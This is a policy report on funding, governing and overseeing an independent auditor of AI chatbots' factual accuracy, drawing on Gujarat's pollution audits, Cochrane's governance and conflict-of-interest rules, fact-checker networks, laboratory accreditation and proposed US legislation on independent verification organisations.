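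Random assignment requires several auditors to choose from. The Gujarat experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. A single accuracy auditor could instead randomly assign graders and outside specialists to the systems it audits. It could also pay them partly for matching the custodian's marks, but if the custodian is unreliable, graders would learn to copy the custodian's mistakes.

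An accuracy auditor tests public chatbots as an ordinary customer, so a developer can't fire it for giving a low score. The Gujarat auditors lacked this protection. Where the auditor can reach a hospital tool only through the vendor, the hospital should buy the tool only if the vendor agrees to testing by an auditor it didn't choose.

The effect on polluters is the least likely to carry over to AI developers. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, while a developer with a high error rate may face only bad publicity.

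Evidence from finance suggests that letting companies pay their own evaluators also causes problems outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

### Pooled funds and levies

Pooling money can separate the payer from the auditor even when the money comes from industry. An early example is the association that more than 20 business owners founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. The association became the first TÜV, one of Germany's technical inspection organisations. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses it as a model for AI.

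One proposal is an AI Assessment Fund to which each leading developer would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Under the proposal's estimate that top companies' capital spending is $19 billion to $100 billion, each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

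The amount is more than enough for an accuracy auditor. A levy of 0.006% on a single company with $100 billion in capital spending would cover a $6 million budget. But capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its computing has little of its own, while a company that builds data centres for other developers has a lot. A charge based on revenue from AI products would be a fairer way to fund an accuracy auditor.

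A larger problem is that contributions would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. The fund would stop any one developer from punishing its assessor, but several could leave together after a bad year, much as Meta left fact-checking. The boiler owners had more reason to stay because they insured one another and would share the cost of a missed fault. AI developers don't share the cost of each other's wrong answers, and may benefit from a rival's bad score.

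A levy required by law would keep developers from threatening to withdraw their funding, although legislators could then threaten to repeal it. Without a law, developers could sign contracts committing them to pay for five years, with the first two years paid in advance.

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to auditee-pays, all of which have drawbacks for an accuracy auditor:

| Who pays | Main attraction | Likely problem for accuracy audits |
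|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care about errors that lead to claims, and few everyday errors do |
| A pool run by a regulator | Developers can't choose or dismiss the auditor | A government can cut the budget or steer the choice of questions |
| Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work | They need to know the error rate | Each can wait for others to pay and then read the results |
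| An industry levy | It spreads the cost, and a small rate raises a lot | Developers can leave together if it is voluntary |

Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention but recommend no model, because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few exceptions they cite. Insurers look less promising for accuracy audits than for safety audits. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong deadline for claiming benefits, that person loses money, but probably nobody files an insurance claim.

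### Endowments

An endowment would free the auditor from annual fundraising, but at a typical spending rate of 4% a year, a $6 million annual budget would require an endowment of $150 million. A founder who could raise that much might reasonably prefer to spend some of it on more tests.

A company can fund a body that oversees it without being able to take the money back, as Meta does with the Oversight Board. Meta committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. With this funding, the board has been able to criticise Meta's plans for fact-checking. But the trust spends its capital as well as its returns, so the board will eventually need more money from Meta.

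A partial endowment is more realistic. At the same 4% spending rate, $30 million would provide $1.2 million a year, as much as one large funder would give. If a donor gives shares in an AI developer, the auditor should sell them immediately. Otherwise, giving that developer a poor score could shrink the auditor's own endowment.

### What a round would cost

The figures in this budget are illustrative, except those taken from the earlier test design. One round puts 2,200 questions to ten systems, which yields 22,000 answers. If two people independently grade a tenth of the answers, at ten minutes each per answer, the work takes about 730 hours. Grading every answer this way would take over 7,300 hours.

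| Work in a normal year | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the answers by hand | 22,000 × 3 minutes | 1,100 |
| Grade a tenth of them twice | 2,200 × 2 × 10 minutes | 733 |
| Custodian's regrading | 2,000 × 10 minutes | 333 |
| Write and check new questions | 550 × 8 hours | 4,400 |
| Total | | 6,567 |

At $100 an hour, including overheads, that comes to about $657,000. Two-thirds of it pays for writing and checking questions, so cheaper AI grading would save less than a founder might expect. The first year would cost more because all 2,200 questions are new. Writing them would take 17,600 hours and cost $1.76 million, bringing the first round to almost $2 million.

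Small errors in these assumptions can change the total cost a lot. If a question on drug doses takes a pharmacist and a doctor 20 hours in total, 550 such questions would cost $1.1 million instead of $440,000. A founder should time the writing of perhaps 50 questions before asking for money.

A body with $6 million a year could therefore run the basic test and also pay for managers, tests in other languages and harder projects such as testing hospital tools. It would also need money for lawyers, because an auditor that names large companies should expect some lawsuits. Lawsuits affected 20.4% of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network survey in 2025, up from 16.4% the year before.

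### Limiting the damage when a funder leaves

The auditor should cap each funder's share of its income. With a 20% cap and a $6 million budget, losing the largest funder would cost at most $1.2 million a year. A reserve of $2.4 million would cover the gap for two years.

| Largest funder's share | Income lost each year | Two-year reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $6 million |
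| 75% | $4.5 million | $9 million |

More than a third of the organisations in the fact-checkers' survey got at least 75% of their income from one source, as in the last row of the table. Few could realistically save enough to cover a year and a half's budget.

A two-year reserve is reasonable, since many of Cochrane's British groups closed even though they had about 19 months' notice that their funding would end. An auditor that set aside 5% of its income would need eight years to save $2.4 million, so the founder should ask for the reserve as part of the first grants. Only the board should be able to release it, and only to replace lost income.

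The cap is useful only if the auditor counts funders properly. A pool filled by ten developers counts as one funder if they can close it together, and so do a foundation and a company controlled by the same person. A workable mix might be:

| Source | Amount a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research agencies of two different governments | $1.2 million each | 40% |
| Two unrelated foundations | $0.9 million each | 30% |
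| Developers, through a pooled levy | $1.2 million | 20% |
| Training and tests for hospitals, libraries and other buyers | $0.6 million | 10% |

Developers would pay a fifth of the costs through a pool they couldn't control, and would have no direct contract with the auditor. If they refused to join the pool, the auditor would do better to start smaller than to accept money from individual developers.

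The cap also needs an exception for emergencies. If one of the governments withdrew, income would fall to $4.8 million, and the other government's $1.2 million would become 25% of it. Refusing the money above the cap would make the shortfall worse. The auditor could allow two years to get back under the cap and publish the higher share in the meantime.

### Disclosing the money

The International Fact-Checking Network requires independent fact-checkers to name on their websites every source that supplied 5% or more of the previous year's revenue. They must also ensure that funders have no influence over their conclusions. For an auditor with $6 million in annual revenue, the threshold would be $300,000, which is too high for money from developers because a company could give $290,000 a year without being named. The auditor should disclose everything it receives from a developer, however small,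 including free computing and travel.

An auditor should disclose its funding before it publishes any results that the funding supported, which Epoch AI failed to do with FrontierMath. It should refuse any grant that prevents it from naming the funder or publishing the agreement.

Each report should carry its own funding statement, because other people's records of its funding can be wrong. The research database Scopus listed Pfizer as a funder of 117 Cochrane reviews. *Analysis of Cochrane systematic reviews* checked the original documents and did not find the company among the funders. Without a clear statement in the reviews, Cochrane would have struggled to prove that it had kept to its own ban.

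## Setting up the board and the conflict-of-interest rules

A developer that doesn't control an accuracy auditor's funding can still try to influence its people, and so can a government or a host institution. Before registering the auditor, the founder should identify who could dismiss the director, cut the budget or stop a report.

### Five legal forms

The table gives the usual arrangement for each legal form, though a contract or a statute can change most of it.

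| Legal form | Who can dismiss the director | Who can cut the budget | Who can stop a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent charity | The trustees | The trustees, or a funder that leaves | The trustees, unless the charity's rules forbid it |
| Unit of a host institution | The host | The host and its funders | The host |
| Membership association | A board elected by the members | Members who stop paying fees | The board |
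| Government agency | Usually a minister or the head of the parent department | The legislature or the finance ministry | The minister, unless a statute forbids it |
| Company with a public-benefit duty | Directors elected by the shareholders | The directors, or investors who refuse more money | The directors |

A charity has no owners, so nobody can sell it to an AI developer. Cochrane is a charity under English law, and its board members are its trustees. In written answers to its members, Cochrane (2018) explained that trustees decide by majority vote and must act in the charity's best interests, whatever the people who elected them want. The risk is that a bare majority can do almost anything the charity's own rules don't prohibit.

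An auditor is quicker to set up as a unit of a host institution, which already has offices and a payroll. The International Fact-Checking Network is a unit of the Poynter Institute. Its director and staff are Poynter employees, its advisory board is only consultative, and Poynter's president has a seat on that board. A host also has its own ties to companies. In February 2025, Poynter added Microsoft's journalism director to the National Advisory Board that guides the whole institute (Poynter, 2025). This tie may be harmless for a fact-checking network, but an accuracy auditor based at Poynter would be testing Microsoft's Copilot.

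If the auditor needs a host organization at first, the hosting agreement should let it leave with its name, website and private test set. By contrast, Cochrane owns its groups' websites, and a group that withdraws can't keep using the Cochrane name.

Members govern an association, so it matters who joins. According to the International Fact-Checking Network's *The advisory board and our pool of assessors*, 16 of the advisory board's 20 seats go to fact-checking organisations that the network has already approved. Up to four independent members can take part in other decisions, but they don't vote on applications, and six votes are enough to admit an applicant. If an accuracy auditor worked this way, developers would have the strongest reason to join and would end up governing the body that scores them. An association can keep industry out. The International Society of Drug Bulletins has a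 policy of removing full members that have any financial or advisory relationship, paid or unpaid, with the healthcare industry (ISDB, 2018). An association of libraries, hospitals and consumer groups could have a similar rule for the AI industry, if enough of them would pay the fees.

A company with a public-benefit duty can raise money from investors, and its directors must weigh the public benefit against profit. But under Delaware law, for example, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they can also sell the company.

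### State and party control

A government agency could have a steady budget and the legal power to demand access to hospital tools, but it would be hard to keep independent. In August 2025, for example, President Trump fired the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau published weak jobs figures.

The IFCN bars state-controlled organisations and those whose editorial work is controlled by a political party or politician. Organisations that merely receive state or party money can still qualify if an assessor finds a "clear and unambiguous separation" of editorial control. An accuracy auditor that got 40% of its income from two governments could pass this test. A government agency would pass only if a statute kept ministers from choosing questions, seeing scores early or replacing the director over a result they disliked.

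The International Fact-Checking Network bars its own staff from joining political parties or publicly supporting candidates. An accuracy auditor should apply the same rule to its director and graders, and exclude serving politicians and officials from its board.

For most founders, an independent charity is the best of the five forms. Its main weakness is the power of a majority of trustees, which the founder can limit when writing the charity's rules.

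### Designing the board

Suppose the board has nine members who serve three-year terms, with three seats opening each year. Three outside bodies, perhaps a national academy of sciences, a federation of consumer groups and a library association, each fill one of those seats. Anyone who took control of one of these bodies would control three seats after three years, still a minority. Even someone who controlled all three bodies would need two rounds of appointments to get a majority.

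Members should serve a limited number of terms. Each term should be fixed, so that an appointing body can't recall a member over a vote it dislikes. Cochrane, for example, lets its co-chairs serve at most two terms of two years.

Developers should have no seats on this board, but the auditor needs some of what they know, such as how a product handles a search. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, hears from interested organisations through a separate advisory council. Its trustees appoint representatives from more than 50 organisations to the council, and most seats belong to the organisation rather than the individual, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Trustees announce Advisory Council appointments* (2026). The council advises the trustees and the boards that write the standards. Members appointed in 2024 got three-year terms (IFRS Foundation, 2024).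 An accuracy auditor could put developers on a similar council, alongside hospitals and consumer groups, and publish the minutes.

The board should hire the director and approve the budget and the protocol, but it shouldn't see the scores before the public does. A separate panel of nine specialists would settle disputed marks and sign off on the results. It could refuse to sign only if the auditor had departed from the protocol or if more reference answers turned out to be wrong than the protocol allows, and it would have to publish its reasons. Once the panel signed, the report would come out on the planned date.

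Trustees remain legally responsible for a charity, so its lawyers will probably want the board to be able to stop a report in an emergency, such as a court order against publication. The rules should list those emergencies and require the board to announce each time it stops a report.

### The expulsion of Peter Gøtzsche

Rules like these matter most when a board is in conflict with one of its members, as Cochrane's was in 2018. The member was Gøtzsche, a co-founder of Cochrane and the director of its Nordic centre in Copenhagen, who had been elected to the Governing Board. On 13 September the other 12 board members voted on whether to end his membership of the organisation. Six were in favour, five were against and one abstained.

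Four of the five opponents resigned the next day. *Why we resigned* (Gartlehner, Hammerstein and colleagues, 2018) called the expulsion "disproportionate" and warned against expelling "inconvenient members". Board members had to defend every board decision in public, and the four felt they could not defend this one. *Statement of Cochrane Work Review Group Editorial Base on recent developments* (Verbeek, 2018) reports that two appointed members then had to leave as well, because a Cochrane rule kept elected and appointed members in proportion. Within three weeks the board had lost seven of its 13 members, including Gøtzsche.

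In its statement, Cochrane (2018) blamed a pattern of "disruptive and inappropriate behaviours" over many years. It accused Gøtzsche of repeatedly presenting personal views as Cochrane's, for example in an expert report for a criminal trial, which the board said he had written on the Nordic centre's letterhead. The board also objected to a 2015 letter to the *British Medical Journal* that suggested Cochrane editors were protecting the drug industry. He later apologised for the letter. The board said it had warned him many times, had commissioned a review by an independent lawyer, and had no objection to his scientific opinions.

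Gøtzsche gave a very different account in the Nordic Cochrane Centre's *A moral governance crisis* (2018), describing a board that rubber-stamped the executive team's proposals and a leadership increasingly reluctant to upset drug companies. He had won his seat in 2017 with the most votes of 11 candidates. He then proposed barring all review authors with financial ties to companies whose products they assessed, and said the executive team had stalled on the proposal. In *What is the moral collapse in the Cochrane Collaboration about?* (2019), he wrote that he was expelled mainly because he had challenged the chief executive's control over the board.

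Outsiders can't fully settle this, because the board kept much of the evidence confidential. But the votes show that the board was less divided over his conduct than over the penalty. Eleven of the 12 members agreed that he had breached the trustees' code of conduct, and the twelfth abstained, so at least four of the five who voted against expelling him must have thought he had broken the rules.

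The appeal was the weakest part of the process. Gøtzsche had a right to make his case again, but only to the same board, which had lost four of his supporters and gained no new members. On 25 September it confirmed the expulsion unanimously. Hawkes (2018), in *Cochrane board confirms dismissal of director at appeal*, wrote that only those who had voted to sack him remained. By the published count, one member who had opposed the expulsion and one who had abstained did not resign in protest, though they may have been the two appointed members who had to leave.

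*Moral entrepreneurship, the power‐knowledge nexus, and the Cochrane “crisis”* argues that both accounts are partly true and that the two sides meant different things by good governance. Gøtzsche's side mainly meant strict methods and independence from industry, while the board also meant accountability to outsiders and decent working relationships. The Cochrane Council's *Report to the Governing Board* found that members were split too, with some supporting the board, some calling for it to resign and some worried about whether the process was fair. It advised Cochrane to review how it ends memberships. The board's co-chairs, Koster and Burton (2018), replied that they supported open expression of differing views, and welcomed four newly elected members.

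An accuracy auditor can avoid several of these problems:

- Removing a board or panel member, or the director, should take two-thirds of everyone entitled to vote. Cochrane would have needed eight votes out of 12, and it had six.
- Someone outside the auditor, such as a retired judge, should hear appeals.
- The rules should include lesser penalties, such as a suspension or a ban on speaking for the auditor.
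- Members who lose a vote should be able to publish a short dissent instead of having to resign.
- Resignations should never force other members out.

A panel member who thinks the auditor is too lenient with a developer also needs someone other than the board to complain to. If the board later removed the member for a good reason, many people would still assume it was punishing a critic.

### Cochrane's conflict-of-interest rules

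Cochrane's conflict-of-interest rules go beyond its ban on industry-funded reviews. *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content* (Macbeth, Webster and colleagues, 2020) sets out what the people who write and edit reviews may do. Most of the rules cover the 36 months before the review starts.

| Interest | Review authors | Editors |
|---|---|---|
| A job at a company with a stake in the topic | Barred | Barred |
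| Owning such a company, or a patent on the treatment | Barred | Barred |
| Consulting or speaking fees, paid travel, shares, research funding | Up to a third of the authors, but not the first or last | Barred |
| Company money that went to their employer and that they don't control | Declare | Declare |
| Published opinions, or ties to a group with a political position | Declare | Declare |

The first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher. Until 2020, only a majority of authors had to be free of conflicts. The requirement is now "at least 67% (two-thirds)", which is slightly inconsistent because two-thirds is 66.7%. On a team of nine, six conflict-free authors would meet the fraction but not the percentage. An auditor's rules should state the required number of conflict-free people.

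A payment of any size counts as a conflict, even for unrelated work, if the payer makes the treatment under review or a rival to it. Authors who helped run a trial can't judge its quality or decide whether the review includes it.

Cochrane treats deliberate failure to disclose as scientific misconduct, and its policy calls for a full audit of compliance every three years. Its Conflict of Interest Panel advises on disputed cases and, together with Cochrane's research integrity editors, rules on possible breaches. The panel reports to the editor in chief, who makes the final decision on some appeals. An accuracy auditor should use an outside arbiter instead, because its own managers will be tempted to keep a good grader despite a conflict.

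Cochrane's *Conflict of interest policy* (2025) covers its groups and boards. Everyone in a core role must declare their interests each year, and Cochrane publishes the declarations. Most people must cover the previous 36 months, but members of the Governing Board must cover the previous ten years. None of them can work for a drug or medical device company. Cochrane can remove people who break the rules from their roles and can strike a whole group off its register.

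Gøtzsche wanted to exclude all authors with conflicts of interest, and the drug bulletins' society has a rule nearly as strict. The argument for allowing some is that experts without conflicts are scarce. *Moral entrepreneurship* says that "only a tiny fraction" of senior researchers have no industry connections. AI may have the same problem, since developers employ or fund many of the people who understand their systems best.

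### How well disclosure works

Nearly all authors now make some kind of conflict-of-interest declaration. Hakoum, Anouti and colleagues found declarations in 194 of the 200 systematic reviews they examined in *Reporting of financial and non-financial conflicts of interest by authors*. At least one author reported a conflict in 49% of the Cochrane reviews and 33% of the others. Cochrane's authors may have more conflicts, or its rules may lead them to disclose more. The second explanation seems likely for conflicts of opinion, which authors reported in 19% of Cochrane reviews and 5% of the others.

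Specific requirements also help. Roseman, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Reporting of conflicts of interest from drug trials in Cochrane reviews*, found that only 30% of 151 Cochrane drug reviews gave any information about who had funded the trials they covered. Cochrane tightened its reporting standards that year. According to Cochrane, a later study found this information in 84% of recent Cochrane reviews and 15% of reviews published elsewhere. But the reviewers were disclosing other people's funding, which they had little reason to hide.

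People are less reliable when they declare their own financial interests. In the United States, drug and device companies must report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. Researchers can check doctors' declarations against it.

*Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* examined 683 authors who presented at a surgical society's meetings in 2023 and 2024. It reports that 12% had a significant conflict they hadn't disclosed and that 88% "did appropriately disclose", but most of that 88% had no significant conflict to disclose. Of the 165 authors who did have one, about half (82) didn't disclose it. *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* found almost the same rate, 37 of 73.

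*Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* found that of 149 American doctors who had written about pelvic mesh and received more than $100 from industry, only 28 declared a conflict. Many of the undeclared payments were under $1,000, so some doctors may have thought they were too small to matter. *Conflicts of Interest Among Authors of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* found similar problems in reviews of melanoma treatments. Of the 25 authors with conflicts, 20 had declared none and the other five had declared only some of theirs.

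It's less clear how much these conflicts change the conclusions. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covers 31 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight. The conclusions favoured the drinks in 18 of the 22 reviews by authors with food-industry ties, and in only one of the other nine. Among the melanoma reviews, the conclusions favoured the treatment in nine of the 12 with conflicted authors and five of the 11 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

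AI has no equivalent of Open Payments, so an accuracy auditor would have to check for itself whether developers are paying its graders. It could require graders to let an outside accountant inspect their payment records, and choose a few graders at random to check each year. It could also ask developers to confirm that they haven't paid anyone on the published list of graders, and report any developer that won't answer.

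### Filling a nine-person panel

Under the two-thirds rule, at least six of the nine people on the grading panel must be free of financial conflicts. The chair and deputy chair should be among them, just as a Cochrane review's first and last authors must be free of conflicts. A payment from any developer in the round should count as a conflict, because someone paid by one company may gain when a rival scores badly. For the same reason, conflicted members shouldn't vote on any results, even those of companies that didn't pay them, though they can explain the medicine or the law to the others.

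Appointing only six members who declare no conflicts would be risky. At the two surgical meetings, about 15% of the authors who disclosed nothing had a significant conflict. At that rate, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of the six had a conflict, which would break the rule. If all nine members declared no conflicts, the chance that fewer than six were actually free of them would be only about 3%. The auditor should therefore try to fill all nine seats with people who have no conflicts, and give up to three to specialists with conflicts only when it can't find their expertise elsewhere.

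Five candidates show how the rules would work in practice.

| Candidate | Under Cochrane's rules for authors | Decision for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Left a developer two years ago and still owns shares | Barred because of the recent job | Barred until three years after leaving, and until the shares are sold |
| Married to a developer's employee | No bar | Barred while the spouse works there or the couple own shares |
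| Finished a consulting contract with a developer last year | Allowed within the one-third limit | Can take one of the three conflicted seats |
| Does research with free model credits from a developer | Probably a conflict if the researcher controls them | A conflicted seat, or a full seat if someone else controls the credits |
| Outspoken critic of AI | Declare | Full seat |

Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so the former employee may have to wait much longer than three years. That is unlucky for the candidate, but holding the shares would be a conflict of interest because their price could depend partly on the scores.

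Cochrane's policy defines "personal relationships" to include a spouse, but sets no rule about them. An accuracy auditor needs a rule excluding panel members whose spouses work for an AI developer, because the couple share an income and because panel members see the private test set. A grader who worked on the test set at home could leak questions without meaning to. This rule would exclude many good candidates in cities where developers employ a lot of people, so the auditor may have to recruit elsewhere.

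A consultant who is still under contract with a developer should stay off the panel, since panel members know the questions and the developer is paying for the consultant's advice. After the contract ends, the main worry is that the consultant may hope for another one. The auditor can reduce this risk by having panel members agree not to work for any developer during their term or for a year afterwards.

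The free credits are the hardest case to decide. Cochrane counts research funding from a company as a conflict, but it is more lenient about trials in which a company only helped, for example by supplying the drug, and the researchers kept full control. Credits are similar to free drugs, but a researcher whose next project depends on them has a reason to keep the developer happy. Free access that any member of the public can get shouldn't count as a conflict.

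The critic would probably draw the most complaints from developers. Cochrane requires authors to declare their published opinions but never bars them for those opinions, and an auditor that barred people for their opinions would let developers remove anyone who had criticised them in public. Graders also don't know which system wrote an answer, so a critic would find it hard to mark down a particular company. The critic shouldn't rule on a disputed answer that rests on their own research, and should avoid commenting publicly on the tested products while on the panel. Payment from a publisher that is suing a developer is a financial conflict like any other.

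## Who checks the auditor, and who must act on its findings

An accuracy auditor that writes its own rules, applies them and disciplines its own staff needs someone outside to check its work. It also needs someone to act on the results, as the Workado case showed. Once buyers, insurers or courts use the scores, developers have more reason to press the auditor for better ones, so outside checks become more important.

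### How standards bodies divide the work

With an electric kettle, for example, a committee writes a safety standard, a laboratory tests the kettle against it, and a certifier uses the laboratory's report to decide whether the kettle can carry a safety mark. A national accreditation body checks the laboratory and the certifier. Accreditation bodies also assess one another under mutual recognition arrangements built by two international associations, ILAC for laboratories and IAF for certifiers. A test report from Bogotá should therefore be credible in Berlin, although a German regulator can still ask for a second test.

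ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards, the IEC, publish a standard for each kind of checker.

| Standard | Who follows it | Competence | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Validate test methods, estimate the uncertainty of results, and compare results with other laboratories where possible | Keep looking for threats to impartiality, and remove or reduce them |
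| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products and services | Use staff qualified for each type of product | Don't design, make or sell the products certified, or advise on them; leave the decision to someone who didn't do the evaluation |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Use assessors who know the field; reassess everyone at least every five years, with visits normally no more than two years apart | Don't offer the services being accredited; leave the decision to someone who didn't do the assessment |

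A new accuracy auditor would most resemble a testing laboratory, so ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard to aim for. It would need ISO/IEC 17065 only if it began issuing certificates. Accreditors already deal with some software. For example, a US government programme accredits the laboratories that test voting machines.

Most of the laboratory standard applies to accuracy tests. To validate its method, an auditor could show that its graders catch errors planted in a set of answers. Its estimate of uncertainty would include the margin of error and the share of reference answers that are probably wrong. It would be harder to find assessors who understand AI testing well enough to challenge the auditor's choices. An assessor who only checks paperwork could approve a carefully documented test full of questions that users don't ask.

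Mutual recognition would also be less useful for AI audits than for tests of products such as kettles. A foreign accreditor can vouch for a Colombian auditor's competence, but a chatbot's error rate in Spanish is weak evidence of its error rate in German.

### Certificates for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation that manages AI to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. The standard also lists controls, such as recording where data came from, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems by setting requirements for what audit teams must know about AI and how much time they need.

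Neither standard sets a maximum error rate. A vendor of hospital summaries could hold a valid certificate while 20% of its summaries contained a mistake, if it had assessed the risk and was following its own procedures for managing it. A hospital therefore needs to ask for the error rate separately.

### The fact-checkers' lighter version

The International Fact-Checking Network uses a much simpler process. An applicant submits evidence that it meets 31 criteria. An outside assessor, usually a journalist or media expert who knows the country, then acts as what the network's *Code of Principles* calls the "first filter". The advisory board reviews the assessment and votes. Approval expires, so fact-checkers must reapply. The public can also complain about any that break the code.

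This is cheap enough for small organisations, and an assessor who knows local politics may spot a front for a political party that a foreign accreditor would miss. But the criteria mostly concern how fact-checkers work, such as whether they disclose their funding and correct mistakes, and none limits how many of their verdicts can be wrong. Most of the board's members also come from fact-checking organisations, so applicants depend partly on the decisions of colleagues and competitors.

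The network can't sign its own code because it doesn't publish fact-checks, so it publishes a transparency report instead. Every chain of checkers ends with a body that has no higher body to check it. Accreditation bodies have their peers assess them, while the network relies on readers who care enough to look at its report.

In its first year, an accuracy auditor could ask a statistician, a librarian and a doctor from outside the organization to examine its work against a published list of criteria, and print their report in full. It would then have a couple of years to prepare for the more demanding process of accreditation as a laboratory.

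### Testing the testers

Laboratories also take part in proficiency testing. An organiser sends identical samples to several laboratories, and each measures them without knowing the others' results. A laboratory whose result is too far from the rest has to find out why.

Two accuracy auditors could do the same with a chatbot. Each draws its own questions from the same kinds of real use and tests the same product in the same weeks, since the developer may change it later. They will almost never get identical error rates. A gap should trigger a review if it is larger than

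z × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and z sets how strict the comparison is. Suppose each auditor asks 2,200 questions, and they find error rates of 5.0% and 7.2%. With the usual z of 1.96, any gap above 1.4 points triggers a review, and this one is 2.2 points.

The usual threshold is too sensitive for a whole round, however. If two equally good auditors compared results on ten systems, they would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the ten gaps were independent. Raising z to 2.81 reduces that chance to 5% and raises the threshold in the example to 2.0 points. The gap is still large enough to trigger a review.

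The review then has to find out why the two auditors' results differ. Both could grade the same 500 saved answers, using the same reference answers. Suppose the first auditor marks 30 wrong and the second marks 44 wrong, with 26 in common. That leaves four answers that only the first marked wrong and 18 that only the second did. If they were equally strict, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the second auditor is almost certainly stricter. A third party should regrade the 22 disputed answers to decide which auditor is right. If the two had agreed on nearly all 500, the cause would more likely be their questions or how they collected the answers.

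There is no second accuracy auditor yet. A university group could run a smaller test with 550 questions of its own. At error rates around 5%, that test would reliably detect only gaps of more than about two percentage points, even with the less strict z. Writing the questions would cost about $440,000 at the rates assumed earlier, so the auditor might arrange this every second or third year.

A cheaper check is for the outside custodian to slip 40 answers with known mistakes into the graders' normal work. If the graders caught 34 of them, their true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 93%. That range is wide, but the check would still be precise enough to identify a grader who was barely reading the answers.

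Neither check catches mistakes that both sides share. If both auditors had copied the World Health Organization's position on COVID-19 in mid-2020, they would have agreed and both been wrong. The same could happen if they used the same AI grader. Auditors in a proficiency test should therefore write their reference answers separately and use different grading models.

### Proposals for overseeing AI auditors

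Deb Raji's 2021 proposal included a board to oversee certified auditors. Another idea is an audit standards board, which would write the rules for auditors and revise them as AI changes. It could decide, for instance, whether an abstention counts as an error, so that different auditors' scores are comparable. It would also need to inspect auditors' work to know whether they were following its rules.

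The accounting profession has an inspector of this kind. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It visits the largest firms every year, examines some of their audits and can fine them or bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want funders to pay for independent studies of the quality of AI audits, and to publish the results.

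People from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and from UL Solutions, a testing company, contributed to that paper. The new body could end up overseeing all three. Their expertise is useful, but the government would need to make sure that the standards didn't just describe what testers already do.

A separate inspector would also be a large institution for overseeing only one or two accuracy auditors. It makes more sense to have an inspector set up for safety audits cover accuracy as well, or to rely on laboratory accreditation.

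Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a different model in its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. A government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each IVO develops its own technical criteria and tests the companies that volunteer. Companies that pass get a seal of approval, and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. The government can withdraw the licence of an IVO that loses its independence from the industry.

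Fathom expects companies to compete for the seal by making their systems safer. They could also look for the easiest IVO, as factories in Gujarat did when they chose their own pollution auditors. This would be harder to spot if IVOs used different criteria, since a company that passed with one IVO and would have failed with another could say the two were measuring different things. A government that wants this model to work should assign IVOs to companies at random, or at least require all IVOs to run a common test.

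### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a bill that news reports call the Great American AI Act. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would have the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation certify independent verification organizations to audit large developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it would also restrict the states for three years.

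The two representatives then turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925 and dates it 23 July. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether their frameworks are good enough.

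Several of the bill's rules for IVOs would suit an accuracy auditor:

- An IVO sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first.
- The government can order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, much as in proficiency testing.
- An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out not to meet the required level of safety, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.
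- Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reports every year on whether the IVOs are independent of the AI industry.

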